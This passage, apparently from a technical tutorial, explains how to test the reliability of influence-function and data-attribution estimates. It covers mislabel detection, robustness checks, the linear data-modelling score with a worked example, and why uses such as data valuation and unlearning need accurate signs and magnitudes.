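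Another option is to divide every gradient by its length. Wang, Deng and colleagues include this as a setting for TracIn. In logistic regression, it cancels the factor 1 − p, so a well-fitted example counts as much as a badly fitted one with the same inputs. But an example with p = 0.999999 would then get full weight even if removing it changed nothing.

### Finding wrong labels as a test

Some researchers validate influence estimates indirectly, by testing whether they help with a practical task. Koh and Liang did this with a spam filter, after flipping some of the labels in its training data. Checking emails in order of their estimated influence on their own loss found the flipped labels faster than starting with the highest training loss. Koh and Liang repeated the test 40 times with different flipped labels, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

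The result shows that the ranking is useful, but not that the sizes of the estimates are right. The test doesn't check their signs either, because an example's estimated influence on its own loss is never negative when the Hessian is positive definite.

A method's success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that it accurately predicts how deleting a training example affects a test image. Li, Li and Chen corrupted 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels and ranked the images by a form of leverage, which they had derived as a measure of how unstable an image's attributions are. The top 20 percent of the ranking contained 94.1 percent of the wrong labels, even though the score doesn't predict the effect of a deletion on any test image.

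### Checks that users can run

| Check | Extra training needed | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the damping or run the solver for longer | None | Estimates that depend on these settings | Errors that all the settings share |
| Change the seed | One full run per seed | Estimates specific to one run | Errors that all the runs share |
| Compare with the PBRF | A short run per deleted example | Solver and linearisation errors | Differences between the PBRF and retraining |
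| Retrain on random subsets | Tens to thousands of full runs | Poor predictions for large groups | Errors in scale, sign or single estimates |
| Retrain without the example | Many full runs per example | Any error larger than the remaining noise | Errors smaller than the noise |

The natural first check is to recompute the estimate with different damping and a different solver, since this needs no retraining. If an example goes from harmful to helpful when the damping rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the sign of its estimate depends on an arbitrary choice. Agreement between settings is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right. In the earlier regression with four points, the estimate for the outlier is a quarter of the true change in the slope, and every accurate solver would give that same wrong answer with any seed.

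The choice of optimiser can also affect how good an estimate is. Basu and colleagues trained LeNet on handwritten digits with four different optimisers. The Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining averaged 0.56, with a spread of 0.11. The correlations varied little between random initialisations.

Researchers usually test new attribution methods with the linear data-modelling score. They retrain the model on random subsets of the training data and, for each subset, add up its examples' attribution scores to predict the retrained model's output on a test example. The linear data-modelling score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured outputs.

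Suppose there are four training examples, A, B, C and D, with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1. We train on every pair and measure the log-odds of the correct label on one test example, with these invented results:

| Subset | Predicted by adding scores | Measured log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 2.0 |
| A and C | 6 | 1.7 |
| A and D | 4 | 1.8 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.9 |
| B and D | 1 | 1.0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.4 |

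The predictions put two neighbouring pairs of subsets in the wrong order, and the Spearman correlation is 0.89. Subtracting 6 from every score wouldn't change the correlation, because the subsets are all the same size and so every prediction would fall by 12. All four training examples would then appear harmful. A high linear data-modelling score therefore doesn't show that the estimates have the right sign.

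Wang, Deng and colleagues note that tests of this kind typically take hundreds or thousands of retrainings, though researchers can reuse the models. With 50 subsets, a Spearman correlation of 0.3 for a single test example has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.53. Researchers usually average the correlation over many test examples, which measures the method as a whole more precisely but leaves the quality of any one estimate uncertain.

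### Which uses need the right size?

A good ranking of the training examples is enough for choosing which labels to inspect or looking for possible causes of a wrong prediction. Errors do little harm in either case because a person checks each selected example. Deleting examples that appear harmful also requires the estimates to have the correct signs.

Paying data owners in proportion to their influence requires estimates with the correct ratios. If two contributors' true effects are in the ratio 11 to 1, they should receive 92 and 8 percent. In the regression with four points, the true ratio was 11 to 1 but the estimated ratio was 3 to 1, which would change the split to 75 and 25 percent. The ranking is still right, but the smaller contributor would receive three times the correct share.

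Other uses need the actual size of the effect. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, machine unlearning, differential privacy (which limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data) and cross-validation rely on numerical error bounds. For example, the unlearning method in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds noise to match the error in its estimate of the retrained model. If the assumed error is too small, the privacy guarantee no longer holds.
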